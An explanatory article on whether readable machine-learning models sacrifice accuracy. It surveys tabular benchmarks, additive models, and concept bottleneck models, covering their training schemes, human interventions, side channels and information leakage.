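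Interactions do sometimes matter. For example, a large debt may be harmless for someone with a high income. Many additive models therefore allow terms for pairs of columns, which a reader sees as a coloured map instead of a curve. Eleven columns have 55 possible pairs, 23 have 253, and 100 have 4,950. Software usually keeps only the most useful pairs, but if debt is in one of them, its curve no longer shows its whole effect, and the reader must add the value from every map in which debt appears. Schneider, Bischl and Thomas measure readability by counting the columns a model uses, the interactions, and the effects that change direction, such as a risk that first rises and then falls.

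Accuracy can also depend on these pair terms. The explainable boosting machine, a widely used additive model that builds its curves from many small trees, lost to a rival additive model in an earlier comparison but beat it in a later one. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, which reports the later result, attributes the difference to the earlier study setting the number of interactions to zero.

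### Comparisons across many tables

The FICO data are a single case, chosen by Rudin. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test on a larger scale. It compares seven additive models with seven standard machine-learning models on twenty tabular datasets, with every model extensively tuned (68,500 runs, or about 245 for each pairing of model and dataset). It concludes that there is "no strict trade-off" on such data. This rules out the idea that only black boxes can be accurate, but a black box could still be slightly more accurate on most of the datasets. The study also dates from 2024, before the models that now lead the field.

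*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* covers far more data. It tests nine readable methods on 137 regression datasets (where the output is a number) and seven on 79 classification datasets. It tests no black boxes, so it can compare readable models with each other but can't show how much performance, if any, is lost by using a readable model instead of a black box.

In regression, the choice of model mattered a great deal. The explainable boosting machine came first, followed by symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, while linear models and single trees did much worse. Linear models lost most where the relationship was far from linear, and all the methods did about equally well where one column closely tracked the output. In classification, the boosting machine had a slight advantage and most of the others were hard to tell apart. Symbolic regression ranked lower on larger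 datasets, as one would expect if more data reveal patterns that a very simple model cannot represent. Its formulas stayed very short however much data there was, probably because the selection rule penalised length too heavily.

Obster, Ciolacu and Humpe (2024), in *Balancing Predictive Performance and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, did find a tradeoff. They predicted daily bicycle traffic in four cities from the weather, public holidays, lockdowns and new bike lanes. They fitted three versions of each type of model: one with few parameters, one with many, and one with settings tuned on the training data. They ranked the models for readability by type, using a scale from earlier literature, and then by number of parameters within each type. Among the readable models, those that were easier to read predicted significantly worse, but there was no such relationship among the black boxes.

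This fits a frontier that rises and then flattens, where going from a very simple model to a richer readable one improves the predictions but further complexity adds little. SupRB's results suggest that the curve flattens at different points for different tasks, since its rule sets kept up with random forests on nearly linear tasks but fell behind on airfoil noise. Obster and colleagues limit their conclusion to this one dataset, and their ranking depends on a partly subjective order of model types.

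### The new leaders on tabular data

Since about 2025, the strongest competitors on tables have been foundation models, large networks trained in advance on many other tables. They take a new dataset as input and predict its missing outcomes without further training. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built *TabArena*, a continuously updated benchmark for comparing such models with older ones. From 1,053 datasets in earlier benchmarks, they kept 51, leaving out images, artificial data from exact formulas, and tables with fewer than 500 training rows. The remaining data is mostly the kind for which Rudin expects simple models to suffice. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), tuned CatBoost, a leading version of boosted trees, comes first on none of the 51.

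*TabAbax* (2026) reports results from November 2026 on another benchmark, Beyond Arena, which has 44 regression and 98 classification datasets. The table below gives the best version of each of four kinds of model. Elo is a rating from chess, in which a lead of 400 points means winning ten comparisons for every one lost. "Room to improve" is how much lower the best method's error was than the model's, averaged over the datasets.

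| Model | Regression: Elo | Room to improve | Classification: Elo | Room to improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,498 | 3.5% | 1,405 | 9.7% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,182 | 9.1% | 1,169 | 20.6% |
| Random forest | 924 | 14.4% | 962 | 27.6% |
| Linear model | 793 | 24.5% | 949 | 31.0% |

In classification, the linear model performs about as well as the random forest, which Breiman graded A+ for prediction. It also ranks near the top more often than the forest, which suggests that on some tabular datasets it is about as good as any other model. But the foundation model would beat the linear model in about 14 of 15 comparisons, and the gap is even wider in regression.

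These results count against the strongest version of Rudin's claim. Very complex networks have made progress on these benchmarks, whereas Rudin wrote in 2025 that they "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems, "because they can't". A likely reason is that the argument linking noise to simplicity assumes an analyst who learns from a single dataset and has to simplify to avoid overfitting. A foundation model has already learned from other tables, which can protect it from overfitting without restricting it to simple functions.

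It is less clear how much performance is lost by using a readable model here, because none of the 41 methods in the Beyond Arena results is an additive model or a small optimised tree. Rudin would object that a linear model poorly represents readable models, and the regression results in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* support that objection. An additive model might close much of the gap. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. That may still be roughly right, and whether the remaining predictive power justifies using an unreadable model depends on the decision at stake.

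### Where a single input means nothing

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes tables, where a column such as age or number of past strokes is informative by itself, from raw data such as images, sound and text, where a single pixel, bit or word is not.

Even accurate simple models are hard to interpret on raw inputs such as pixels, because a single pixel has no fixed meaning. The pixel in row 40 and column 60 may show a cat's ear in one photograph and the sky in the next. Moving the camera slightly to the left changes almost every pixel, though the photograph still shows the same cat. A rule about one pixel can therefore be as short as any loan rule and still have no clear meaning. Simple methods classify handwritten digits well, for example, but a list of dark and light pixels doesn't tell a reader what makes a 7. Additive models are also hard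 to read on such data because they need a curve for each input. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so the model would need that many curves, and there would be over 11 billion possible pairwise interactions.

Text is an intermediate case. "Refund" means something by itself, and a weighted list of words can make a readable filter for customer complaints. But such a list gives "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same score because it ignores word order.

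On photographs, speech and general language, no simple model over raw inputs competes with large neural networks, as even Rudin grants. In their 2021 guide, Rudin and colleagues recommend scoring systems, small trees and additive models only for tabular or similar measured data. For raw inputs, they suggest methods that compare a case with stored examples, or neural networks whose internal parts stand for separate concepts. Such networks need not be less accurate, according to the guide, but a person cannot work through them by hand.

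Noisy outcomes can make it possible to simplify a model even when its inputs are raw data such as pixels. *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (INFORMS, 2026) describes Rudin's work on a network that predicts breast cancer from mammograms years in advance. Rudin's team found that the network relied heavily on differences between the left and right breast, and they replaced opaque parts of it with an explicit comparison of the two sides. The much simpler model predicted nearly as well. Radiologists can look at the regions it compares, whereas a list of pixels would be of little use to them. Concept bottleneck models go further by first using a network to turn the pixels into named concepts, which then serve as the columns of a table.

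## How does a concept bottleneck model work, and what accuracy does it cost?

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. A network turns a raw input, such as an X-ray, into values for a fixed list of named concepts, such as "bone spurs" and "narrowed joint space". A label predictor then predicts the answer from those values alone. Researchers had built such models for faces and animals by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with a simple method, which resizes one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept and trains each unit to match people's labels for that concept.

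At most the second part of the model is readable. The first part, which turns pixels into concept scores such as "bone spurs: 2", is as hard to follow as any other neural network.

### Three ways to train it

An image $x$ has true concept values $c$ and a correct answer $y$. The network $g$ predicts the concepts from the image, and the label predictor $f$ predicts the answer from those concepts, so the model's output is $f(g(x))$. The concept error, summed over all concepts, is $L_C$, and the answer error is $L_Y$.

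Independent training fits the two parts separately:

$$\min_g \sum L_C(g(x), c) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_f \sum L_Y(f(c), y).$$

The label predictor learns from true concept values, although in use it receives predicted ones.

Sequential training fits $g$ in the same way, freezes it, and then fits $f$ to its predictions:

$$\min_f \sum L_Y(f(g(x)), y).$$

The label predictor can now allow for the network's usual mistakes, for instance by giving less weight to a concept that $g$ predicts badly.

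Joint training fits both parts at once:

$$\min_{f,\,g} \sum \big[ L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda\, L_C(g(x), c) \big].$$

Here $g$ can shift a concept's value to improve the answer, even if the value then measures the concept less accurately. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalizes that inaccuracy. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network, and a very large $\lambda$ gives the same result as sequential training.

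### Knees and birds in 2020

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists also grade. The other was to identify 200 bird species in CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The knee errors below are root mean square errors, in grades.

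| Model (2020) | Knee error | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the knee task, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. On the bird task, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

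The knee task suits the design unusually well because radiologists use these same signs to assign the grade. The concept labels also helped because they contain some information about the grade. Nobody had assessed most of the signs in patients who never developed arthritis, and the researchers set those values to zero.

Koh and colleagues also analysed an idealised case in which everything is linear and the answer depends on the input only through the concepts. With $k$ concepts, $d$ input numbers, and noise variances $\sigma_C^2$ in the concepts and $\sigma_Y^2$ in the answer, they compared how far each model's error exceeds the lowest possible error when there is a lot of data. The independent bottleneck's excess, divided by the ordinary model's, is at most

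$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{k}{d}\Big) \cdot \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_Y^2}.$$

With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs, $\sigma_Y^2 = 1$ and $\sigma_C^2 = 0.1$, the ratio is at most 0.1. A short list of concepts measured with little noise can therefore improve accuracy, provided the list is complete.

The bird results are harder to interpret. A single crowd worker had labelled each photograph, often unreliably, so Koh and colleagues gave all photographs of a species the concept values that most of them had. These values identify the species exactly. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) instead trained classifiers on each photograph's original labels, and the best identified only 37.5% of the birds. The original labels are noisy, so this isn't a strict limit. But a model that gets 80% right probably uses more information than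 the annotators recorded, and small differences in CUB accuracy mean little.

The joint bottleneck model made fewer errors than an ordinary network when the image backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the joint bottleneck misidentified 48.2%. The bottleneck probably relied less on the background because many species share each concept, so each concept appeared against many backgrounds during training.

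### Correcting a concept by hand

An intervention replaces a predicted concept value with the correct one and recomputes the answer. Suppose a linear label predictor for knees uses three concepts, each graded from 0 to 3:

$$\text{grade} = 0.1 + 0.6 \times \text{narrowing} + 0.7 \times \text{spurs} + 0.4 \times \text{hardened bone}.$$

For one X-ray, the network predicts 1 for narrowing, 2 for spurs and 0.5 for hardened bone, so the grade is $0.1 + 0.6 + 1.4 + 0.2 = 2.3$. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and sets that value to 0. The grade falls to 0.9, and the radiologist can see that the spur value accounted for the whole change.

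In Koh and colleagues' tests, correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. On birds, they corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and had to correct several groups to get a large gain. These figures are optimistic because the corrections came from the dataset's labels, not a human expert, and so were never wrong.

The effect of correcting concepts also depends on the training method. With all ten knee concepts corrected, the independent model was the most accurate, because its label predictor had learned from true values. A joint model with a low $\lambda$ got slightly worse when the researchers corrected its concepts. This could happen if, for example, joint training squeezed the spur values into the range 0 to 1 and tripled their weight to 2.1. A radiologist who entered a true value of 3 would then add 6.3 to a grade that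 only goes up to 3.

In the knee X-ray task, interventions also worked less well when the label predictor was linear, and therefore readable, than when it was a small neural network. Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

### When the list leaves something out

Suppose a list of bird concepts covers the colour of the feathers and beak but not size. Crows and ravens both come out as "black feathers, black beak", and no label predictor can separate them. If 60% of such birds are crows, the best it can do is always answer "crow" and be right 60% of the time. In general, if the concepts take definite values, the highest possible accuracy is

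$$\sum_c P(c)\, \max_y P(y \mid c),$$

which is the share of cases that have the most common answer for their combination of concepts. Better training cannot raise this limit.

Having too few concepts can severely limit accuracy. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) uses a task built from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with 256 classes and only six yes-or-no concepts. These concepts have 64 possible combinations, so a model that passes on only yes or no can predict at most 64 of the classes. Most bottlenecks pass on graded scores instead. These scores can carry information about the answer that isn't part of the concept's meaning, which is called leakage. For example, a "black feathers" score of 0.93 instead of 0.97 may hint that the bird is a raven.

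Adding the missing concepts can help only if someone labels them and the network can learn them. Koh and colleagues dropped eight of the 18 available knee signs because each was absent from at least 95% of the images, and including them made the predicted grades less accurate.

### Concept embeddings

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues kept the list and widened each entry. For every concept $i$, their network produces two vectors (lists of numbers), $\mathbf{c}_i^+$ for when the concept is present and $\mathbf{c}_i^-$ for when it is absent. It also estimates the probability $p_i$ that the concept is present, and passes on the mixture

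$$\mathbf{c}_i = p_i\, \mathbf{c}_i^+ + (1 - p_i)\, \mathbf{c}_i^-.$$

If the model gives "white wings" a probability of 0.1 and a person knows that the wings are white, the intervention sets $p_i$ to 1, and the label predictor receives only $\mathbf{c}_i^+$ for that concept. The method also makes these corrections at random during training so that the label predictor learns to respond to them. In the experiments, it made them a quarter of the time.

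These models were about as accurate as ordinary networks or better, and interventions still worked. On CelebA they beat a network without concepts by about five points, and on one artificial task they beat plain bottlenecks by up to 45 points.

The vectors themselves are unreadable. In one experiment with 28 concepts, each vector had 16 numbers, so the label predictor received 448 numbers while a reader saw only 28 probabilities. The vectors for "white wings" also formed clusters by species, so they encoded much more than wing colour. When Saralajew and colleagues predicted the species from the visible scores alone, accuracy fell from the full model's 76.9% to 69.7%. For models trained on the labels for each photograph, it fell from 67.5% to 52.2%.

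Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues see it as an advantage that their models tolerate a few wrong corrections, and suggest that the "incorrect" vector still carries information about the answer. But if a person can enter the wrong wing colour and still get the right species, the stated wing colour had little effect on the prediction.

### A path round the concepts

A side channel is a path from input to output that bypasses the named concepts. The simplest version adds extra units to the bottleneck that training can use freely. This removes the limit set by an incomplete concept list, but Koh and colleagues warned that it undermines interventions, because the side channel may carry its own version of the concept that a person corrects. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues later confirmed this, finding that models with such units were accurate but that correcting their concepts barely changed their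 accuracy.

Other side channels look more readable. In one design, a readable predictor computes a score from the concepts and an opaque network adds a correction. In another, the model learns a set of logical rules about the concepts, and a network chooses which rule to apply to each input. A lender using the second design could show an applicant the rule it used to reject her but could not explain why the network chose that rule.

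Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe all these designs, including concept embeddings, with one scheme. One network predicts the concepts, another predicts the side information, and the label predictor uses both. To switch the side channel off, they replace its output with a fixed value that doesn't depend on the image, such as its average over the training data. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of $N$ test cases in which the answer stays the same:

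$$\text{SIS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}_i = \bar{y}_i\big],$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the normal answer and $\bar{y}_i$ the answer with the side channel off. A score of 60% on 1,000 images means that 400 answers change.

Like fidelity, the score can be misleading when one answer is common. For example, a model that labels 80% of faces as young scores 80% even if it labels every face as young when the side channel is off. Debot and Marra used a stricter version of the score on their digit task because some answers were much more common than others, but they did not use it on faces.

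They also turned the score into a training method that penalizes the model when its normal answers differ from those it gives without the side channel. A larger penalty makes the model rely more on its concepts, so the designer can choose how much accuracy to give up.

The tests covered five designs and two tasks. On CelebA, the models judged whether a person was male, young or attractive from other facial attributes, which are not enough to determine the answer. On MNIST-Addition, the models added two handwritten digits, and the concepts identified those digits, so the sum could be computed from the concepts alone. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, which means they relied heavily on their side channels, even on MNIST-Addition, where some of them could have computed the sum from the concepts.

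With the penalty, models whose label predictor was a neural network added the digits accurately while barely using the side channel. Those with simple, readable label predictors were accurate only when they relied on it. To see why, suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is true. No weighted sum of the two concepts can express this, but a weighted sum is enough if the side channel supplies "the first and not the second" and "the second and not the first" as inputs. The weights are then simple, but the inputs they apply to have no names to tell the reader what they mean.

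A better predictor that is still readable can avoid this choice. When Debot and Marra used rules from a decision tree in the rule-based design, it achieved nearly perfect accuracy and independence on the digit task.

On CelebA, the penalty lowered a linear model's accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%. Without the penalty, many of the largest weights for predicting whether someone was young were on unnamed numbers from the side channel, whereas with it the largest were on concepts such as grey hair. The penalty also made interventions more effective. An earlier remedy, randomly switching off the side channel during training, reduced reliance on it less than the penalty did.

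### Lists written by a language model

Hand-labelled concepts restrict a bottleneck to datasets that somebody has paid to annotate. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the annotators with two existing models: GPT-3, a language model, and CLIP, a vision-language model that scores how well a phrase fits a picture. Their method works as follows:

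1. Ask GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, the things usually seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to.
2. Delete phrases that are too long, that nearly repeat a class name or another phrase, or that fit none of the training pictures well.
3. Use CLIP to score every remaining phrase on every training picture.
4. Take an existing image network and learn, for each phrase, a weighted sum of the network's features that rises and falls with CLIP's score. Drop the phrases that match poorly.
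5. Learn a linear label predictor in which each class uses only 25 to 35 concepts.

This was the first concept bottleneck for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. It had 4,505 concepts and was 71.95% accurate, compared with 76.13% for the ordinary network. Across five datasets, accuracy fell by 2.4 to 5.0 percentage points.

People could use the readable layer to fix mistakes. The model had labelled a strainer as a poke bonnet because the concept "a hat" scored highly, and setting that score to zero corrected the answer. Changing ten weights by hand corrected the model's answers on 38 validation pictures but made its answers on 17 others wrong. Other errors came from missing concepts. For example, two species of snake may differ only in fine patterns that are hard to describe.

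Without human labels, though, a concept means whatever CLIP's score happens to track. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, identified a further problem. Steps 4 and 5 both compute weighted sums, and a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. If $h$ stands for the image network's features, $W_c$ for the concept weights and $W_f$ for the label weights, then

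$$W_f (W_c\, h) = (W_f W_c)\, h.$$

With enough concepts, the model can behave like an ordinary linear classifier on the features, whatever the concepts are called. Linear bottlenecks were over 85% accurate on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, even when the concepts were random strings of letters.

Tapli and colleagues' remedy, CBM-Suite, adds a non-linear step to the concept network. With this step, irrelevant concepts lower accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points. Even with relevant concepts, accuracy was 82.3%, compared with 91.3% for a linear classifier on the same features. Distillation from that classifier raised accuracy to 85.5% without a side channel, but Tapli and colleagues say the distilled models still need to be checked for leakage.

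Long lists of concepts are also hard to read. In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) argue that a bottleneck should use a few correct concepts for each picture and give an accurate answer. In their tests, models often traded correct concepts for high accuracy.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) removes the list of concepts. A vision-language model writes several captions for each picture, a filter removes class names, and a separate text classifier predicts the class from the captions alone. A person can read everything the classifier receives, but can't see how it gets from the captions to the class, because the classifier is itself a neural network. Adding a phrase typical of the correct class to each caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points on the most difficult classes. This shows that the classifier responds to the text, but choosing the phrases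 required knowing the correct class.

### The best results on large image collections

The table gives published accuracies on ImageNet. LaBo and HybridCBM are two other bottlenecks that start from concepts written by a language model.

| Model | What the label predictor uses | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Label-free bottleneck (2023) | GPT-3's concepts | 72.0% |
| LaBo (2023) | A language model's concepts | 84.0% |
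| HybridCBM (2025) | A language model's concepts and learned vectors | 83.7% |
| CBM-Suite (2026) | GPT-3's concepts, with a non-linear step | 81.6% |
| Caption bottleneck (2026) | Captions | 73.9% |

Much of the variation in accuracy comes from the underlying image networks. LaBo's 84.0% is from its original paper, while Cagliyan and colleagues list it at 72.1% among models that use an older type of image network. HybridCBM translates its learned vectors into phrases, but when Cagliyan and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to rate the phrases for birds, only 46% were rated as having anything to do with the species.

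A fair way to estimate how much a bottleneck reduces accuracy is to compare the same image network with and without it. Tapli and colleagues did this on ImageNet100. With ResNet-50, an older network, their best bottleneck was 90.1% accurate and a linear classifier was 91.3% accurate. With the strongest network they tried, the figures were 96.1% and 96.6%. The gap was much larger on Places365, a dataset of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, where a distilled bottleneck on ResNet-50 reached 35.4% and the linear classifier 47.3%.

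## Do the concepts in a bottleneck mean what their names say?

The accuracy of a bottleneck counts in favour of readable models only if the named concepts produce it. Suppose a model has to tell tigers, zebras, lions and horses apart, all equally common, and its only concept is "has stripes". Knowing whether an animal has stripes narrows four animals down to two, so the model should be right at most half the time. But the network passes on a score between 0 and 1, and training might settle on these scores:

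| Animal | Has stripes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | yes | 0.91 |
| Zebra | yes | 0.97 |
| Lion | no | 0.02 |
| Horse | no | 0.06 |

Every score rounds to the correct value, so the concept is 100% accurate by the usual measure. The label predictor can still identify all four animals from their scores, because 0.91 always means a tiger and 0.97 always means a zebra. But a person who reads "has stripes: 0.97" learns only that the animal has stripes.

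Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two forms of leakage. Both definitions use mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which is how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. In task leakage, the score $\hat C_i$ reveals more about the answer $Y$ than the true concept $C_i$ does:

$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y).$$

In the example, the true value gives one bit of information, since it halves the number of possible animals, and the score gives two. Inter-concept leakage occurs when a concept's score reveals more about another concept than the true value does. Knowing whether one of these four animals has stripes doesn't help predict whether it has hooves, but the stripes score also reveals whether it has hooves.

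Leakage can also make corrections fail. To mark a concept as present, people often set its score to the 95th percentile of the scores from training. In this example, that score is 0.97, so someone who confirms that a tiger has stripes changes the model's answer from "tiger" to "zebra".

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before the label predictor receives it would solve the problem in this example. It helps less when there are many concepts, because eight yes-or-no values have 256 combinations, enough to give each of the 200 bird species in CUB its own code. The standard CUB labels already form such a code because all photographs of a species share the same labels, so a network can recognise the species by any means and then output that species' labels. Saralajew and colleagues found that a simple classifier could recover the species from a bottleneck's unrounded scores 69.0% of the time and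 from the rounded scores 68.5% of the time. When they instead trained the bottleneck on labels specific to each photograph, rounding lowered the figure from 57.2% to 52.1%.

### One concept that did the work of ten

Researchers noticed the problem within a year of the 2020 revival of concept bottlenecks. According to Saralajew and colleagues, Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that graded scores can carry information about the answer that hard 0-or-1 values cannot. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues trained models to grade knee X-rays with only one of the ten concepts, and compared them with a label predictor given the true value of that concept. The table shows the range of errors, in grades, across the ten concepts.

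| Model | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Predictor given true values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With nine of its ten concepts missing, the joint model lost very little accuracy and did much better than a predictor given the true value of the remaining concept. A score labelled "bone spurs" must therefore have encoded much of the grade itself. The independent and sequential models performed similarly to that predictor because the grade played no part in training their concept scores.

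Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects a score. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg color" missed the leg. The researchers suspected that existing saliency methods might not suit bottlenecks, so this evidence is weaker.

### Why training allows leakage

Standard training rewards a score for predicting its concept but does not penalise it for carrying other information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that a score could encode the entire picture and still predict its concept.

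To measure leakage, they left some relevant facts off the concept list and tested whether the model's internal values revealed them anyway. If $N$ is an omitted fact, $Z$ the internal values, $C$ the true concepts and $H(N)$ the total uncertainty about $N$, their measure is

$$\frac{I(N; Z \mid C)}{H(N)}.$$

This measure is the share of the uncertainty about the omitted fact that the internal values remove, beyond what the true concepts already reveal. It should be zero for a perfect bottleneck.

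They also proposed a stricter model, which adds a penalty during training that pulls each yes-or-no concept's score towards +3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If every striped animal scores about 3, the noise hides any small difference between tigers and zebras. The table compares an ordinary bottleneck with the version with the strongest penalty. MPI3D and Shapes3D are pictures of simple objects whose shape the model has to name, CIFAR-10 is small photographs in ten classes, and AwA2 is photographs of animals.

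| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, strict | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the first two datasets, the listed concepts, such as an object's colour or size, are poor predictors of its shape. The ordinary bottleneck still predicted the shape almost perfectly, so nearly all of its accuracy came from leakage. On MPI3D, concept embeddings leaked more (43.2%) than a network trained without concepts (35.0%).

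Leakage was much smaller on CUB and AwA2, and the strict model was only two to four points less accurate. This may be partly because the listed concepts already reveal most of what was left out, so little remains to leak. On CIFAR-10, even the strongest penalty barely reduced leakage, and Almudévar and colleagues concede that removing it completely is difficult when the pictures vary a lot.

The strict models predicted the concepts about as well as the ordinary ones. They also responded better to corrections on CIFAR-10 and CUB, where correcting many concepts in an ordinary bottleneck sometimes increased its errors. On AwA2, which had little leakage to begin with, the two kinds of model responded almost identically.

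### Random words and wrong attributes

Another test of whether names matter is to replace them with irrelevant ones. Tapli and colleagues did this with the random strings described in the previous section and with words from a Wikipedia article on Roman law. With the Roman law words, linear bottlenecks again stayed above 85% accuracy on ImageNet100. For one picture, the most active concepts included "jurisprudentes", "record" and "handle".

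Even their non-linear concept network, which does respond to the choice of words, was around 60% accurate with irrelevant words on a task with 100 classes. A vision-language model gives any string a similarity score with any picture, and that score depends on what the picture shows. Together, 2,500 of these scores can describe a picture quite well, although no person could read the description. If a bottleneck does equally well with random words, its performance clearly does not depend on what its concepts mean. But a bottleneck that does worse with random words may still leak information when the words are sensible.

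Tapli and colleagues also offer a way to check a concept list before training. For each picture, they take the 100 highest concept scores, convert them into shares $p_j$ that add up to 1, and compute the entropy $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$. The entropy is low if a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum, about 4.61, if all 100 are equally active. On ImageNet100, it was 3.66 for concepts written by GPT-3, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings, equivalent to an even spread over about 39, 90 and 96 concepts. On CUB, it was 4.31 for human-annotated attributes, equivalent to about 74 concepts, and 4.49 for Roman law, so the annotated attributes stood out only a little more.

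The low contrast on CUB suggests that vision-language models are poor at recognising fine details of birds. Panousis and Marcos tested this directly and found that CLIP was only slightly better than chance at telling which attributes a bird had. Bottlenecks built on its scores nevertheless classified species about as well as those built on attribute predictors trained with human labels. Their Clarity measure is meant to expose this. It is the harmonic mean of three quantities:

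$$\text{Clarity} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{S} + \dfrac{1}{P} + \dfrac{1}{A}}.$$

Here $S$ is the share of concepts that are inactive for a picture, $P$ is the share of active concepts that the annotator marked as present, and $A$ is the accuracy of the final answer. A harmonic mean is low if any of its components is low.

The most accurate model in the main comparison used CLIP's scores and identified 83.2% of the birds correctly. It based each answer on about 51 of the 312 attributes, but only about eight of those (15%) were correct, and its Clarity was 0.33. The model with the highest Clarity, 0.72, used a trained attribute predictor. It identified 77.5% of the birds correctly and based each answer on about 11 attributes, 54% of which were correct.

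Clarity detects false concepts but not codes hidden in the scores of true ones. The tiger and zebra scores would pass, because "has stripes" is correct for both animals. Clarity also needs reliable labels for every picture, which Panousis and Marcos acknowledge as its main limitation.

### What the bird scores respond to

A concept score can be correct for the wrong reason. Saralajew and colleagues found that CUB's species-wide labels matched what annotators had recorded for each photograph only about 82% of the time. Some labels didn't match because the bird's legs were out of view, or because a female lacked the colours seen in most photographs of her species. If a network's scores reflected only what it could detect in the photograph, they would therefore match the species-wide labels about 82% of the time. The bottlenecks they tested matched about 95% of the time, so they must have inferred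 some attributes from the species.

To find out where the information came from, they made each concept score depend on only a small patch of the picture. They trained the scores on concept labels alone, then measured how well a simple classifier could identify the species from those scores.

| Area behind each score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the picture | 95.8% | 72.1% |
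| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

With patches of 33 pixels, species accuracy fell by 29 points but concept accuracy fell by only five. Species accuracy ended up close to the 37.5% that classifiers reached from the annotators' own records. Most of the extra information about species therefore seems to come from outside the area where a person would look for the attribute. The networks differ in more than patch size, so the drop does not measure this effect exactly. Training the 33-pixel model jointly on concepts and species raised species accuracy to 55% but lowered concept accuracy to 71%.

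Even small patches were often in the wrong place. With species-wide labels, the patch that most affected a score was near the right part of the bird for 80% of head attributes but only 18% of body attributes. Scores for bellies, wings and tails came mainly from the head, the easiest part to identify a species by. Training on labels for each photograph narrowed the gap to 59% for head attributes and 46% for body attributes.

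In a final test, they blurred the part of the bird that a concept names. A score for "yellow belly" should drop when the belly is blurred. In a concept embedding model, the scores fell by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than when they blurred a random area. The same blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so someone watching the concept scores would have seen little sign that the prediction had changed.

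### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, who also led the work on concept embeddings, argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because nobody can name and label everything that matters. An incomplete list limits the accuracy of a model without leakage, and people will not give up much accuracy for readability. A useful model therefore needs some information that the listed concepts don't capture, and designers should ask whether they can control how the model uses that information.

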